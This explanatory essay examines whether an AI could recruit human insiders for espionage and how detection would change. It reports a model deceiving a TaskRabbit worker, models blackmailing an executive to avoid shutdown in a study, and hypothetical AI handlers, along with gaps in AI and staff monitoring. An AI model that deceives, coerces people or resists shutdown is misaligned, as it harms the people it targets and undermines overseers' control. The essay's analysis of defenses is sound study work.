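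The best-known experiment is a small safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). A model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers had assisted the model, and the worker was not working for an employer they could betray.

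An AI could also threaten someone into helping. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of the email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and no real person received a threat.

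The closest real case to an AI recruiting an insider may be that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him. Chail was not an insider, and the chatbot was not recruiting him for a plan of its own. The case is evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a vulnerable person's intention to commit a serious crime, but not that it can recruit a spy.

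### Persuasion and the risk of a report

Evidence that a chatbot can change people's opinions would not show that it could recruit an insider, who risks prison and may have to lie to colleagues for years. An average effect on opinions would also be weak evidence about the unusual person a recruiter looks for, such as Kevin Mallory, who was in financial trouble.

An employee might report even a persuasive AI. To roughly estimate how much that risk matters, suppose the AI approaches employees one at a time until one either agrees or reports it.

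| Chance that each employee agrees | Chance that each employee reports it | Chance of a recruit before any report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1/11, or 9% |
| 3% | 10% | 3/13, or 23% |
| 3% | 1% | 3/4, or 75% |

All the percentages are invented. Still, an employer can make reporting a strange approach easy and free of embarrassment, though it can do little about how persuasive an outside AI is. The calculation also assumes that employees recognize a recruitment attempt. Schultz's handler began by asking for a paid essay on Ukraine and Taiwan, which few people would have reported.

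### Which triggers would survive

| Trigger | Earlier example | With an AI handler |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Reality Winner | Unchanged |
| A source in a foreign service | Robert Hanssen | Gone, unless a foreign service runs the AI |
| An offer that reaches the FBI | Jonathan Toebbe | Mostly gone, because the AI makes the approach |
| A border check | Kevin Mallory | Gone if there is no travel or cash |
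| A colleague's report | Jizhong Chen | Still possible |
| A review of logs | Abraham Lemma | Still possible if somebody reads them |
| A resignation | Xiaolang Zhang | Weaker if the AI pays the insider to stay |
| Visible use of the information | The alleged spy at Rippling | Depends on what the AI does with it |
| The AI's conversations and payments | None known | New, if the operator keeps and reads the records |

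If investigators no longer had a source inside the foreign service, it would matter most in cases where an insider spies for many years. Such a source exposed Hanssen, and others may have exposed Alexander Ma and Ana Montes. An AI acting for itself has no disgruntled officers who could sell its files. A foreign service that runs an AI still employs people who know about the operation, though perhaps fewer than it would need without the AI.

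The records in the last row could more than make up for this loss. The FBI had to buy the KGB's file on Hanssen, but an AI company might already have the equivalent on its own servers if its model had done the recruiting. The file would include the first approach, every request and every reply, with dates, so nobody would need to infer from an employee's reading habits that something was wrong.

That advantage disappears if the AI runs on machines its developer doesn't control, or on a hostile government's. It also disappears if nobody reads the conversations, just as nobody read Hanssen's searches for his own name. Payments are similarly limited as evidence, because an employer does not normally see an insider's bank records.

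People around the insider can still notice unexplained money, odd questions or a sudden interest in other teams' work. John Walker's former wife reported him after about 17 years of spying, and a different handler would not have removed that risk. The insider may also have second thoughts, especially if they discover that a supposed consulting client is an AI.

### What AI developers monitor

Most of what OpenAI has published on internal monitoring concerns its AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, divides its safeguards into three stages: containing models in isolated environments during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that training runs have no internet connection and that work stops automatically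 if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the first model's actions, AI agents investigate suspicious cases, and people respond to the results. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An earlier version, described in March by Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reviewed coding agents' sessions only after they had ended.

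If one of OpenAI's own models tried to recruit an engineer during monitored work, this system might catch the attempt. It would not cover messages from someone else's model to the engineer's personal phone. The employer would then depend on the engineer, colleagues and ordinary staff monitoring.

OpenAI has published much less about monitoring its staff. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company listing "insider-risk programs" among its defenses, along with access controls and limits on outgoing data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after a security breach that year, OpenAI said it was expanding its security logs and reducing standing privileges (access that an account keeps all the time). Outsiders can't judge an insider program they know only by name, though there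 are good reasons to keep its details private.

The company's record on warnings is less reassuring. The Straits Times reported that two employees told executives months before the escapes that security around the models was inadequate, but the executives pressed ahead to meet release dates. That warning was about testing rather than a spy, but a company that expects colleagues to report insiders also needs managers who act on unwelcome reports.

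Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The defense works because weights are large. If, hypothetically, a model took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, removing the whole model would take 100 days. An hour of recorded conversation, at about 30 megabytes, would take roughly four minutes. Limits on volume therefore protect a company's models much better than its plans. Anthropic said at the time that this level of security did not cover sophisticated insiders.

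### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of using a device to intercept conversations. Nobody has alleged that an AI recruited him. The case is relevant because the alleged method, a recorder behind a television, required no access to OpenAI's files. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report on the hearing.

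The table follows the complaint as described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event | Where the evidence came from |
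|---|---|---|
| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan asks a workplace tool about meeting rooms and where executives meet | The tool's records |
| September | He appears near the executive conference room about six times | Cameras elsewhere in the office |
| September 24 to 30 | Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asks about building and hiding a recorder | The chatbot's records |
| About September 28 | He installs the device | OpenAI's later investigation; the room had no camera |
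| September 30 | Staff find the device in a USB port on the television | |
| October 5 | He enters the room and looks behind the television | A camera OpenAI had just added |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him | |

By these dates, the device went unnoticed for two days, but the true period may be longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings on his computer from OpenAI meetings or conversations throughout September. If the earliest was made at the start of the month, recording went undetected for about four weeks.

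Two computer records contained possible warnings before anyone found the device. The first alleged question about meeting rooms came 44 days before the discovery, but many employees need to find meeting rooms. The chatbot prompts, written six days before the discovery, were far more specific. There is no public sign that anyone read them in time. The chatbot's operator might have flagged them, but without knowing where the recorder would be placed, it could have taken them for a hobby project.

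People found the device in a room, and as in most of the earlier cases, investigators moved quickly once they had something to look for. OpenAI told ABC News that it had used its own models to understand the device and establish that a particular employee had planted it. AI seems to have sped up the identification, though the company hasn't explained how much the models contributed.

OpenAI also said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement could be accurate and still leave out the most sensitive things said in the meetings he allegedly recorded. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. Data-loss prevention software might have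 caught the uploads, but it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of them before September 30.

The evidence for the broader espionage theory is weaker than the evidence about the device. A judge granted the engineer bail on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence of trade secret theft, but prosecutors say their investigation is unfinished. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

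### Estimates by type of act

| Type of act | Undetected period in similar cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 day to about 14 months | Asif Rahman's October documents, Winner, Joshua Schulte, Jack Teixeira |
| Unusual reading on a monitored network | At most 7 weeks in one case, at least 16 months in another | Mariam Thompson, Lemma |
| Quiet use of normal access | Several years to about 13 years | Toebbe, Montes |
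| A single act that is over before any review | 2 days to about three and a half years | The OpenAI recorder (alleged), Ma's Hong Kong meeting |

The estimate for public release is the most likely to hold for an insider recruited by an AI, because the victim reacts to the published material regardless of who was behind it. Most of the variation in detection time comes from how visible the release is. Rahman's documents spread on social media within a day, while Teixeira's posts stayed among a small group of friends for most of 14 months. However, an AI that wanted information for its own use would have little reason to publish it, so this row may be the least relevant.

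How soon an organization notices unusual reading depends on how often it checks. The State Department found Lemma through a special review, and he would probably have gone undetected longer without it. Language models could make such checks more frequent. But two cases are weak evidence for a range, and something other than a log may have exposed Thompson. Both people also worked on classified government networks, and a supplier with little monitoring could take far longer to notice the same behavior.

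Quiet use of normal access is the worst case for the defender, and the case with the weakest evidence for an upper limit on how long an insider could go undetected. Toebbe's theft came to light because he wrote to a foreign government, which a recruit would not need to do. Harold Martin took material home for about two decades, and someone who has not been caught may have lasted longer.

The earlier example of spies with a constant chance of capture gives a rough idea of how changing the triggers could affect the time to detection. Spy careers in that example averaged five years, or a capture rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose foreign sources account for half of that rate.

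- **Human handler:** the rate is 0.2 a year, and the average career is 5 years.
- **AI handler, no foreign source:** the rate falls to 0.1, and the average career doubles to 10 years.
- **AI handler whose operator reviews its conversations:** if the review adds 0.5 a year, the rate is 0.6, and the average career is 20 months.

The rates are guesses, and the last line assumes an AI whose operator wants to stop it. Even so, having someone read the AI's side of the conversation could matter more than anything the insider's employer does with its own logs. Staff turnover would also cut some of the spying short. An engineer who leaves after two years can no longer copy files, though the employer may never learn what the engineer took before then.

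The fourth row is the hardest to interpret because an AI might want a person to do something other than pass on information. It could ask a technician to connect a device, or an official to approve a request. Such an act takes minutes, so the victim may discover it almost at once from its visible effects and still be too late to stop it. If there are no visible effects, the record of the act may go unread until something else prompts a search. Ma's three days in Hong Kong, for example, remained secret for up to three and a half years.

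For such an act, how long the insider goes undetected matters less than whether someone checks the act before it happens. OpenAI's 35-second limit applies to stopping an AI after somebody gives the order, and no comparable switch exists for stopping a person. Requiring a second employee to approve the most dangerous changes can stop the act in time, provided that employee is willing to refuse.
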